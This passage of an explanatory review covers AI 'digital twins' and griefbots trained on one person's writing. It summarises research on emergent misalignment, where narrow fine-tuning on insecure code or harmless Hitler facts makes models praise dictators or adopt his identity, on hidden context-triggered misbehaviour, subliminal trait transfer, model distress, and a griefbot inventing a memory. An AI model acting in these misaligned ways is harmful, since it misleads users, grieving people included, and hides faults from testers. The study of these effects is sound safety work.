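Milano and Marocco compared their fine-tuned models with ordinary Qwen told to "act paranoid". The prompted model added notes that it was only an AI and urged the user to seek professional help, while the fine-tuned one did neither. The difference in behaviour is real, but the comparison was uneven because the fine-tuned model was trained on 1,000 examples and the prompted one got only a short instruction. A fair test would put as many of the same examples as possible in the prompt.

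### What a real diary would do differently

All 1,000 synthetic depression examples rewarded a depressed choice, so a model trained on them does best by always making that choice. No real person is that consistent. Suppose Ines expects disaster after 30 of every 100 setbacks and takes the other 70 calmly. As with the misspelling "definately", a model trained on her writing has the lowest loss when it matches her own rate, here 30 percent.

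The synthetic examples also varied everything except the disorder. Settings included the office, the kitchen and the bank, so only the unhealthiness of a response reliably predicted the right digit. In a diary, much else stays constant, such as the writer's town, friends and punctuation, and most of the words depend on grammar and the day's events. Only a small part of the training signal concerns how she interprets those events.

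She will sometimes have good reasons for her gloomy interpretations, too. She may skip the party because she has flu, or predict that a friendship is over because the friend has said so. A model with enough context could learn that she is pessimistic when she has cause, rather than in every situation.

These differences suggest that the synthetic study overstates how strongly a real diary would shift a model, but another difference suggests the opposite. A diary can contain thousands of direct statements of despair, which the training on digits never required a model to write, so it may teach depressed wording very well. The missing experiment would have to test whether a diary teaches the interpretation as thoroughly as the wording.

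Milano and Marocco acknowledge most of these limitations. No clinician checked their examples, and they warn that the model that wrote the scenarios may have given a simplified or stereotyped picture of depression. They call for tests on transcripts from real patients. Transcripts from many patients would make the symptoms more realistic, but wouldn't show whether a model picks up the symptoms as one particular patient has them.

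### What a score on a symptom scale means

The Beck inventory covers sleep, appetite, tiredness and loss of interest in sex, as well as sadness and guilt. A model has no sleep, appetite, tiredness or sex drive to report. *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) applied an eating-disorder questionnaire to models fine-tuned on the posts of online communities. The questionnaire includes items on current weight in pounds and fear of gaining three pounds. A model's answers to either questionnaire are predictions of what some writer would put down.

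In people, a high total on these scales is useful because researchers have checked such totals against clinicians' diagnoses, but there is no diagnosis to check a model's total against. Milano and Marocco accept this and treat the scales as "structured probes", meaning standard questions for comparing one model with another.

*MindShift* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire, is a valid test of personality in language models. When the researchers put a bias into the prompt, large models' scores moved in the expected direction at least 95 percent of the time. The models' answers were also about as consistent across items as people's are. These results are good evidence that the models understood the prompt and the questionnaire, but not much evidence about whether a model that answers like an anxious person will also give anxious advice.

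The MMPI checks whether people answer similar questions inconsistently, which would help anyone testing a twin. This check picked out some models whose results couldn't be trusted. Without such a check, incoherent answers can look like mild illness. Qwen trained on random choices put 0.32 of its probability on the severe depression answers, compared with 0.13 for the healthy version, even though it wasn't trained to seem depressed.

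How a tester extracts the answer can matter as much. Milano and Marocco used only the probabilities of the permitted answers, rescaled to add up to 1, instead of text the models wrote. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would begin with something like "As an AI" 98 percent of the time, pick a severe answer 1.8 percent of the time and pick a mild one 0.2 percent of the time. Its score would be 1.8 / 2.0, or 0.90. The researchers chose this method because it can reveal a leaning that safety training would otherwise hide, but it can also give a nearly maximal score to something a user would almost never see.

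A model's depression and anxiety scores can change for reasons unrelated to mood. Reuben and colleagues noticed that training their models to judge whether one sentence follows from another lowered both scores. The language of the test may also matter. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) uses Russian versions of depression and anxiety scales, partly to find out whether models' profiles persist outside English.

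A symptom scale is most useful for comparing two twins under identical conditions. If Ines's twin puts much more probability on severe answers than the twin of Tomas, the calm novelist, something in her papers has made depressed answers more likely. If Ines filled in the scale while she was writing the diaries, the tester can compare her answers with her twin's item by item. Comparing totals isn't enough, because two people can both score 25, one through insomnia and exhaustion and the other through guilt and self-hatred.

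Even if a twin matched the person's answers on every questionnaire item, that would not test how the twin reacts to the late email from the editor. A faithful twin of someone who hides their depression should score low for depression, just as a faithful twin of the biased manager would deny his bias.

### Distress that was already in the starting model

A model fine-tuned on a person's writing may also show distress for reasons unrelated to that writing. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models tasks and then repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution. Another model rated each reply for frustration from 0 to 10, with 5 and above counting as high.

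Google's Gemma and Gemini models stood out. When the researchers rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers seven times in a row, more than 70 percent of the conversations reached a high rating, compared with below 1 percent for models from other developers. One reply began "I am beyond words" and apologised for its "absolutely abysmal performance". In the worst cases, the text turned into capitals and crying emoji.

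To find out where this distress came from, Soligo and colleagues compared three open models before and after post-training by having each version continue a partly written reply. Before post-training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) were about equally prone to distress. After post-training, Gemma was more prone to it and the other two were less. The finished Gemma moved from calm openings into high frustration 6 percent of the time. Its earlier version did so 2 percent of the time, and the finished Qwen and OLMo never did. Google hasn't published enough about Gemma's training to show which part was responsible.

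People do build personal models on Gemma, and the maker of PaulGPT used an earlier version. Suppose someone fine-tunes Gemma 3 on Tomas's letters. The model might still produce distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting its answers, and his family might wonder whether he had been hiding similar distress.

Comparing the twin with the starting model should expose this, but only if the conversation is long enough. Gemma's average frustration was 1.5 on the first turn and 5.5 by the eighth. A tester who asked a hundred separate questions could find both models calm and then blame Tomas when the twin broke down in a longer chat. Fine-tuning a second starting model on his letters would also help, because breakdowns that happen only with Gemma probably didn't come from him.

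Training on a calm person's writing may not remove a model's distress. Soligo and colleagues first tried ordinary fine-tuning on 650 calm replies, which is close to how one builds a twin, but it did not reduce the distress. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two replies to the same prompt. Training on 280 pairs to favour the calm reply over the frustrated one cut the share of high-frustration replies from 35 percent to 0.3 percent. The pairs involved only number puzzles, but the improvement extended to other questions, and the model did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

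The treated model could still produce distress. When the researchers gave it the opening of an extremely distressed reply, 38 percent of its continuations were highly frustrated, about the same rate as Gemma before post-training. A builder who puts Ines's darkest pages in a calm model's prompt may therefore get similarly dark writing back.

Soligo and colleagues worried that they had only taught Gemma to hide its distress. But they found fewer signs of negative emotion in the model's middle layers as well as in its replies, and adjusting only its last layers didn't work. Both results suggest the change wasn't purely cosmetic. They leave open whether any of this amounts to an internal state, a role or a pattern learned from how people write when frustrated. Developers can make a model sound more or less distressed without changing the source person's writing, so if a griefbot sounds gloomy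 in March and cheerful after an update in April, the difference may reveal nothing new about the person it imitates.

### Copying the signs of cognitive decline

*Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* aims partly to reproduce a person's symptoms, which most builders would consider an unwanted side effect. Mild cognitive impairment, a stage between normal ageing and dementia, can show up in everyday speech as longer pauses, poorer vocabulary and less fluency. A digital twin that reproduced these signs might help doctors follow a patient between clinic visits. The paper also cites an earlier project, A-CONECT, which used similar twins as simulated patients to test ways of talking to people with dementia.

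The researchers chose the five people with the most recorded sessions from a group of about 70 older adults. The five were aged 77 to 83 and scored between 19 and 29 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a 30-point test of memory, attention, language and similar abilities. Lower scores mean greater impairment. The training transcripts included rhythm markers for pauses and tempo.

To judge the results, the team trained a separate program on the participants' real answers. The program estimated the speaker's cognitive score from a question, an answer and background details such as age and interview date.

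| Source of the answers | Error in the estimated score, across the five people |
|---|---|
| The real participants | 0.40 to 1.05 points |
| Their fine-tuned twins | 0.41 to 1.08 points |
| The model without fine-tuning | 3.53 to 5.08 points |

The twins' errors were within 0.05 points of the real person's in every case. At first sight, this is the clearest evidence that fine-tuning on a real person carries over a deficit.

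But the judging program may have been recognising people rather than impairment. It had learned from the same five participants, so if it could identify the speaker, it could roughly estimate the score. A separate test that matched answers to the five participants was right up to 51 percent of the time for the real participants and up to 44 percent for their twins, compared with 20 percent for guessing. If someone with a score of 20 often talks about fishing, their twin might too, and the program might estimate 20 based only on the fishing.

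The results for the model without fine-tuning suggest the same problem. The error was between 3.5 and 5.1 points for everybody. If the model's answers had simply sounded like a healthy speaker's, the error should have been small for people with good scores and large for people with poor ones. The judging program may just have scored these answers inaccurately because they were unlike any it was trained on.

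A stricter test would be to train one twin on a participant's early sessions and another on sessions from after a measurable decline. A program trained only on other people would then estimate each twin's cognitive score. If it rated the later twin as more impaired, by about as much as the person had declined, it couldn't have produced that result just by recognizing the individual. The participants took the cognitive test every six months, so this test might be possible with the existing data for anyone whose score changed enough.

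Even then, the twin would have copied the signs of impairment, which it can do without losing any ability. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini to insert a label for a long pause before a name doesn't make the name harder for the model to retrieve. A tester could give the twin five words early in a conversation and ask for them ten minutes later, as a clinician would with the patient. If the twin reproduced the patient's pauses but recalled all five words, it would have copied the patient's speech without the memory loss.

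## Can training on one person's text change how a model behaves elsewhere?

Fine-tuning on narrow material can change how a model behaves in areas the material never mentions. In the original 2025 demonstration of emergent misalignment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots on about 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security holes, and the models then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes. How often such answers appear depends heavily on the questions asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6 percent on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

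Training a digital twin on a person's writing could give it a flaw that the person never had, in a subject they never wrote about.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

On the selection view, this spread comes from the sort of character who would slip security holes into code unasked. Researchers at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, patterns that people can often interpret. They trained it on the model underlying GPT-4o, because they expected the important features to have formed before post-training, and found a feature that corresponds to a misaligned persona. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) describes several such features. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest control over emergent misalignment, and its activity could be used to predict whether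 a model would show it.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests the idea on an ordinary chatbot, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since only the description changed, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from it. The directions of these differences overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects.

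Blocking these directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding them to the chatbot without any fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. This is good evidence for the selection view, though it comes from a single model. Blocking the directions after fine-tuning was less effective, removing only about a third of the misalignment.

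### What harmless facts about one man did

A later experiment by Betley and colleagues, on what they call weird generalization, used data much closer to a personal corpus than insecure code is. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the training set, which combines 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. No single answer is harmful or identifies him. The 90 questions share an unusual formatting instruction.

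After this training, GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless the prompt included the formatting instruction. With the instruction, it gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time, and 11 percent of its answers to the standard test questions were misaligned. The model had picked up some of Hitler's views from training on facts about his tastes and habits.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the 90 facts without the ordinary examples or the special format. The model identified as Hitler 71 percent of the time after two passes through the facts, and 99 percent after five. When the team put the facts in a prompt instead, without any fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B began to switch identity at about six facts and did so almost every time by fifteen. Its average alignment score on 38 broader questions fell from about 91 to 74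 out of 100. The researchers regard the prompted version as largely role-play, since the models often recognised that the user wanted them to play someone.

Hitler is an extreme case because any large model's original training text contains an enormous amount about him. The facts only had to point to a character whose opinions the model had already learned. Ines, the invented novelist, does not appear in any model's original training text, so ninety facts about her could at most point to a type of person.

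Berczi and colleagues found some support for this difference. Their prompts also worked for American presidents and the Terminator, though less strongly. Prompts listing German cities, Israeli dishes or old bird names had essentially no effect, even with 90 examples. They suggest that a prompt needs a coherent character that is well represented in the original training text.

Fine-tuning doesn't seem to need one person's text to change how a model behaves elsewhere. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-14B trained only to answer numbers with place names, such as "Danzig" for 91. The data contained no nationalist text, but the model began to express German nationalism unprompted and talk about the imperial and Nazi eras.

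Suppose a retired teacher born in Danzig detests nationalism but still uses the German names of the towns he grew up around. A twin fine-tuned on his letters might pick up the politics that the model associates with those names. His letters probably also contain his opinions, which would be evidence that he doesn't hold those politics, whereas the experimental data contained only numbers and towns. The risk is greatest when a builder trains on a narrow slice of someone's writing, such as travel notes, that leaves out their opinions.

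### A new character or a damaged model?

The Hitler model may not have a character in any useful sense. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when asked about its own identity. They conclude that it brings up Hitler and Nazi ideas in any context. A digital twin of a pessimistic parent with the same fault might tell a grieving daughter that she is the one who always expects the worst.

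Graham and colleagues asked each model 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and had another model group the answers into positions that one person could not sincerely hold together. Commercial models averaged 1.06 positions per question, and all the narrowly fine-tuned models were less consistent. Answers from the model trained on insecure code included five incompatible accounts of who it was, and one answer to another question about itself said it specialised in romance writing. The most inconsistent models had also become worse at school mathematics, which suggests more general damage.

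Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model's answers more extreme. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19 percent of the time before fine-tuning, 73 percent after training on insecure code, and 48 percent after training on secure code. Fine-tuning alone could therefore make a twin's opinions more extreme than the person's. A comparison with the twin of Tomas, the calm novelist, would help detect this.

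Mixing unrelated material into the training data may help. Graham and colleagues found that adding innocuous data restored normal consistency in models trained on politically slanted economics answers, though they ran only a few trials.

### Human writing and machine writing

Vetter and colleagues found a contrast between human-written pages and machine-written pairs that matters to anyone preparing a personal corpus. They know of no earlier case in which fine-tuning on human writing caused emergent misalignment. They started with a kind of data that does cause it, subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They fine-tuned four open chat models on 5,400 examples from each subject, then asked every model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned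 if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Between 17 and 35 percent of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and subject. The rate never exceeded half a percent in copies trained on good advice in the same subjects.

Next, the researchers looked for human writing that they expected to have the same effect. They identified 23 internal features that could cause misalignment when amplified, and ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated those features. The top pages included descriptions of villains, texts about domination and control, sarcastic opinion posts and first-person accounts of abuse.

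They then made three kinds of training data from pages linked to three of these features. The raw data paired the prompt "Tell me about this" with the whole page. For the cleaned data, one model wrote a suitable question and GPT-4o-mini tidied the page into an answer, with instructions to keep its content and tone. For the rewritten data, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer, using the page only as inspiration.

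The table shows how Gemma 3 27B changed after training on 1,000 cleaned pages or 1,000 rewritten pairs. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model.

| Training data | Low learning rate: misaligned | Low learning rate: incoherent | High learning rate: misaligned | High learning rate: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned pages | 2.5% | 20.0% | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Rewritten pairs | 2.1% | 4.6% | 10.4% | 9.6% |

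At the low learning rate, neither kind of data caused much misalignment. At the high learning rate, the rewritten pairs led to 25 misaligned answers out of 240, and the cleaned pages led to 11. But the cleaned pages made almost a third of the answers too incoherent to count. Among the coherent answers, the rates are about 12 and 7 percent, so the gap is smaller than it first appears.

Vetter and colleagues have good reason to think the models didn't learn villainy from the cleaned pages, because pages picked at random had much the same effect, with a lot of incoherence and few misaligned answers. The raw pages worked even less well than the cleaned ones, and models trained on them often produced something like web text instead of an answer.

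Dark content did matter once GPT-4o-mini had rewritten it. When trained at the high learning rate, the same model gave misaligned answers 10 percent of the time with pairs based on the selected pages, compared with 4 percent with pairs based on random pages. The rewritten pairs also led to misaligned answers in a model other than the one whose features were used to select the pages.

Many builders turn chat logs into pairs of messages and replies before fine-tuning. If they keep the person's words unchanged, their data is closer to the cleaned pages than to the rewritten pairs. The question-and-answer format alone didn't misalign these models. It is probably riskier to have a language model turn diary entries into interview answers, or to add machine-written paraphrases and commentary, as Branwen proposes for his guardian angel.

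That conclusion is tentative, because a web page makes an odd reply to any question, whereas most text messages were written as replies. Chat logs might therefore change a model's behaviour without making it incoherent, which rarely happened with the cleaned pages. The web pages also came from different authors and had little in common except the feature used to select them, while one person's messages may show the same temperament thousands of times. That repetition could make the effect stronger, or it could give the model enough detail to learn that person's character instead of a generic villain's. No published study appears to have tested this with a real personal archive.

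### How far a trait travels

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* compares models trained on advice in the voice of an evil character with models trained on merely incorrect advice. The evil-character models showed much more misalignment than the others, which showed almost none. They also did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, while the models trained on incorrect advice did worse.

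The near-zero result for incorrect advice conflicts with the 17 to 35 percent that Vetter and colleagues found. The results differ partly because this study counted only clear intent to harm or control people, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. The comparison still suggests that a letter-writer's contemptuous manner is more likely to spread to new subjects than a letter-writer's careless factual mistakes.

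Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far such traits spread. They trained five open models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the same trait appeared in others, such as home repairs. The two rates were closely related:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

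Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. The intercept α and slope β depend on the pair of subjects. For each pair, models of different sizes and from different developers fell near the same line. The researchers predicted each model's rates using a line fitted to the other models. These predictions accounted for a median of 67 percent of the variation in unsafe answers and 94 percent of the variation in sycophantic ones.

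Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the LoRA rank mostly moved a model along a trade-off between how much it learned from its training data and how much its behavior changed elsewhere. If the same holds for models fine-tuned on one person's writing, gentler training will reduce unwanted changes elsewhere only by capturing less of the person.

Changing which layers to train had a different effect. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and the researchers updated only three at a time. For unsafe advice spreading from medicine to home repairs, β was 0.63 when they updated the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated the last three. Suppose α is −1 in both cases (an invented figure). A model that gives unsafe medical answers 84 percent of the time would then give unsafe repair advice 36 percent of the time after early-layer training and 26 percent after late-layer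 training. If it gave unsafe medical answers 50 percent of the time, it would give unsafe repair advice 16 percent of the time after either kind of training, so training the late layers reduces the spread only when the model has learned the trait well.

Training only the later layers didn't stop sycophancy from spreading to new subjects. It was about as common there as in the trained subject, whichever layers the researchers updated. Suppose someone flatters clients in work emails but is blunt with her family. A twin fine-tuned only on the emails would probably flatter her family too, and late-layer training might not prevent it. Adding her family messages could teach the model when she flatters and when she doesn't.

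These models were trained on synthetic answers written to display one trait, so we can't tell from the figures how far a real person's occasional flattery would spread. Forecasting with the line would also require measurements from other models with the same flaw in the same two subjects. Those don't seem to exist for, say, catastrophising about editors and about cars.

### Keeping the flaws in character

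A trait can also spread from one role to another. OpenAI rewarded a chatbot for using creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona, and the chatbot then started mentioning goblins under other personas. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this case to ask when a learned habit stays in the role where the model learned it.

Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models on four habits, one of which was mentioning goblins, under 15 standing instructions. The habit spread less to other contexts when the instruction put the model in an internal state further from its default assistant character. The correlation between distance and containment was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest that all of a model's roles build on the default character, so training close to it changes them all.

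They also found a fairly simple way to limit how far a habit spreads to other instructions. They trained on the new material together with the original model's ordinary answers under its default prompt. Without those answers, Qwen3-4B trained to mention goblins under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 56 percent of answers under that instruction and 39 percent under others. With them, the rates were 63 and 4 percent. A builder could do the same by training on Ines's pages under an instruction to write as Ines, and on the model's usual answers without that instruction.

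This would protect someone who uses the same model for other work, but it would do little for people who talk to the twin, because the model is always in character when they use it. They need protection from flaws that spread from one subject to another while the model is in that role.

Testers can also miss a flaw that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when it was asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on someone's emails might seem calm in a general test and catastrophise only when a message resembles those emails.

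Telling the model during training that it is playing a part has a similar weakness. Training on insecure code had seemed safe when the code was requested for a class, but Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the test questions imitated the classroom wording. GPT-4o hardly ever did. They also repeated the Hitler training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this largely suppressed the Hitler identity in tests without the instruction, but adding the instruction to the test brought it back almost every time. Some models claimed to be Hitler even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. An instruction not to write as Ines could similarly cause a model to do so.

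A twin that stays in character may also readily abandon the person's beliefs when challenged. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 model-written answers in the voice of a historical figure such as Darwin. The researchers had the model assert something false that the figure would have believed, then told it that many experts disagree. It stood by the claim 14 percent of the time, while models with emergent misalignment stood by false claims 56 percent of the time. A more intensive method, training on a written account of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in that character, raised the rate to 62 percent. A tester who asks each question only once could therefore miss whether a twin will defend a person's mistaken belief or only repeat it.

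### Hidden signals in harmless text

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual experiment. The researchers tell a model that it loves cats and have it write sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to cats, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these samples. If the experiment works, the copy names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

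The original explanation for this effect gives little reason to expect a person's despair to pass to a model through unrelated text such as their shopping lists. In that explanation, the teacher is the starting model with a small change, and training a copy of the starting model to imitate the teacher's output, on almost any subject, tends to push the copy towards the same change. A person's shopping lists don't come from a slightly altered copy of the model being trained, so imitating them shouldn't have this effect.

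*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) weakens that argument by reporting that teacher and student don't need to share initial weights, training text, size or architecture. But both are still language models, and no study appears to have shown the effect with a human teacher. People leave unintended clues in ordinary writing, as the teacher from Danzig does with his place names. A model can connect those clues with a trait because it has read other people who wrote that way. This is weird generalization, and it requires no hidden signal.

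Subliminal learning becomes relevant when a model helps prepare the personal corpus. If a builder has a chatbot paraphrase someone's letters, the chatbot's traits could pass to the twin through harmless-looking sentences. Traits may pass even if the model only chooses the text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes Logit-Linear Selection, a method that selects existing data by how well it agrees with the teacher's bias, without the teacher writing anything. A builder who asks a chatbot to pick out the messages that sound most like Ines might do something similar by accident.

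A person's flaws might pass this way from an old twin to a new one. Suppose a family trains a newer model on the conversations of Ines's old twin, after deleting everything gloomy. The remaining conversations could still make the new twin somewhat gloomy. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that in a chain of models where each learned from the one before, a trait that reached the first model faded only slowly.

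The student model may not acquire exactly the teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a different trait sometimes transfers more strongly than the teacher's own. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies can't show whether a student has acquired a liking for owls or just a tendency to mention them. The same doubt would apply to bias, since a twin that often mentions provincial universities isn't necessarily biased against their graduates.

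### Can a builder screen the writing first?

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Mukherjee and colleagues note that shifts along such a direction can predict how behaviour will change. One way to find the direction is to record the model's average activity on answers that show a trait, and subtract its average activity on answers to the same questions that don't:

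v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

A builder could then run each page of the person's writing through the starting model and measure how far the model's activity points along v. Before fine-tuning, the builder could check or leave out the high-scoring pages.

Vetter and colleagues' ranking of web pages is a test of this idea, although they used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of vectors made this way. After they fine-tuned models on the top thousand raw pages for each feature, that feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, so the ranking did pick out text that affects the intended feature. But the human-written pages they tested didn't reliably cause misalignment. A builder who had rejected every high-scoring page would have thrown out a lot of text for little benefit. Some of those pages would have been first-person accounts of abuse, so the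 same screen could flag a survivor's diary as if its author were the abuser.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tries another early warning, measuring whether the first step of training on a text would make misaligned answers more likely. Insecure code scored 0.019, but ordinary friendly chat scored 0.023 and scrambled code 0.032. A cut-off low enough to catch the insecure code would also have rejected the friendly chat. The measure worked better for comparing the same code with and without the classroom explanation, but the scores differed by only about 7 percent. It might help a builder choose between two ways of framing Ines's diaries, but it couldn't show whether the diaries are safe to use.

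Screening page by page could also miss problems. The 90 facts about Hitler were each harmless alone and pointed to him only when combined. A builder would also need a separate vector for each flaw they wanted to detect, since one for malice wouldn't necessarily detect catastrophising.

A short trial run may be more informative than any score computed beforehand. The builder could fine-tune on part of the corpus, then check the model's internal features and its answers on subjects the person never discussed. If the trial produces emergent misalignment, further fine-tuning may repair it, since Wang et al. found that a few hundred benign examples were enough to restore alignment. But Dubiński and colleagues found that even after 10,000 benign examples, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.4 percent of the time when the prompt resembled its original training on insecure code, about ten times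 its rate on ordinary prompts. The repair could also make a twin less like the person, because benign examples in a chatbot's voice would train the model to sound like a chatbot again.

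## What these models do to the people who talk to them

Suppose a woman's father always belittled her work, and after his death she talks to a griefbot of him. The griefbot might belittle her new job, as he would have (a faithful flaw). It might praise the job, so that she gradually comes to remember him as kinder than he was (a flattering copy). Or it might tell her that he had never wanted children, which he neither said nor felt (an invented flaw).

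Adjusting how closely the griefbot resembles her father can't prevent all three harms. Removing his contempt would spare her from hearing it again but would also produce the flattering copy. An invented flaw can hurt her as much as a real one, and it also wrongs her father, who can't deny it.

Most of the evidence about how mourners react comes from two interview studies published in 2026, one from the University of Colorado Boulder and one from Fudan University in Shanghai. The griefbots in both studies relied mainly on the mourners' own descriptions, so the results may not apply to a model fine-tuned on a dead person's letters.

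### Speaking as the dead person or about them

Manning and colleagues, who ran the Colorado study, recruited 16 people aged 22 to 50 who had lost a close relative or friend. Ten chose to talk to a grandparent, and only two had lost the person within the past year. Each participant first described the person's character and way of communicating. They then chatted with two griefbots in random order, for about 20 minutes each, over Zoom's text chat.

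One griefbot spoke as the dead person, while the other spoke about them, like a family archivist. For both, a researcher pasted each message into ChatGPT, checked the reply and sent it on, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

Participants generally felt closer to the first-person griefbot and found it more believable. One woman said it gave her the closure she had badly needed. Another remembered that her grandmother had promised to visit her after dying, and thanked the griefbot for keeping the promise. But a woman who had lost her mother found the first-person version "almost too real" and preferred the third-person one, which felt less like an impersonation. A man disliked the third-person version because it introduced itself as his grandfather's representative, which felt like hearing from a stranger.

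The difference between the first-person and third-person griefbots mattered less than the researchers expected, because participants often ignored it. In several sessions they called the third-person griefbot "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it had introduced itself as speaking about that person. Nobody treated the first-person griefbot as a narrator. Developers can't rely on third-person wording to keep mourners at a safe distance.

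What broke the illusion was usually the wording. A man talking to his stepfather lost interest after a greeting that his stepfather would never have used, even though the griefbot had his background right. A woman whose grandmother used to call her "mija" noticed other Spanish endearments that didn't belong, but let them pass. The woman who spoke of closure also complained that the replies were long and dry, with none of the quick back-and-forth she wanted. (The paper calls the person she had lost her grandmother in one place, her mother in another and her sister in a third, so the details of single cases need some caution.)

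Manning and colleagues conclude that participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was correct. That is a fair reading of what people said, but it doesn't show that factual errors are harmless. Participants could spot a wrong greeting immediately, but they often asked about things they had forgotten or never known, such as a grandfather's student days. GPT-4 had only their descriptions to go on, so its answers were guesses, and nobody in the conversation could tell a good guess from a bad one.

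The researchers didn't vary how many of the dead person's faults the griefbots showed, so they have no data on exaggerated faults. The closest case is a woman whose grandmother used to talk at her rather than with her. She recognised her grandmother in the third-person griefbot's long descriptive replies, but this didn't comfort her. The likeness was a coincidence, because the researchers didn't know about the grandmother's habit, and the instruction to describe someone in the third person would have produced much the same monologue about anybody's grandmother.

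A model that lacks the person's faults can also disappoint people. Glynos and Hurtado Hurtado describe a woman who uploaded pictures and videos of her dead mother to an online service. The resulting griefbot had the right voice and face but lacked her mother's "quirks and foibles".

### Twenty-six people who kept talking

The Fudan study covers much longer use. Li and Lan interviewed 26 people who had used griefbots, which simulate someone who has died, for between one month and two years. Half had used them for six months or less. The users were aged 17 to 40, and 20 of them were women. Most had lost a relative, though one was talking to a simulation of a celebrity she admired.

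Users revised their picture of the dead person as they talked to a griefbot. A 40-year-old woman corrected her father's griefbot when it didn't sound like him, telling it that he never used to talk to her that way. But she also said she would gradually forget his stubbornness and sternness, because "I don't want my father to become like that".

This is the best evidence for the flattering copy, and it is the woman's own account of the change. It doesn't show that the griefbot caused the change, since many people come to remember a difficult parent more fondly without any software. Li and Lan suggest that a griefbot could add to the effect because it builds its replies from what the user has typed in, which repeats those details and strengthens them in memory. If the woman types in only her father's kindness, the griefbot will play a kind father every evening and won't remind her of the rest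 of his character.

The woman who had kept family shame out of what she told a chatbot about her grandmother also showed it an old photograph. The chatbot replied that the day had been windy, and that when her grandmother told her to put on her scarf, she had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman didn't remember this, and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had made it up.

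The chatbot had only the photograph and what she had told it, so it can't have known what the two of them said that day. But she couldn't prove that the scene never happened, and her grandmother was no longer there to ask. When the researchers spoke to her, she was still unsure whether the scarf was a real memory, and nobody has reported whether she later accepted it as one.

When a griefbot of a man's uncle kept forgetting things, the man explained that his uncle was old and it was normal for him to forget. Li and Lan treat this as a way of keeping the conversation believable. It is also the closest thing in either study to an invented flaw, because he attributed a software fault to his uncle. The case is mild, and his uncle may really have been forgetful. But someone who wants a griefbot to be real has a reason to attribute its failures to the person it imitates, and those failures might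 include an outburst of despair that came from the starting model.

Errors could also have the opposite effect. When a griefbot contradicted what users remembered, the mismatch jolted some of them out of the conversation and led them to reconsider how involved they wanted to be. A griefbot that made fewer obvious mistakes would give them fewer occasions to reconsider.

### Can a griefbot rewrite a memory?

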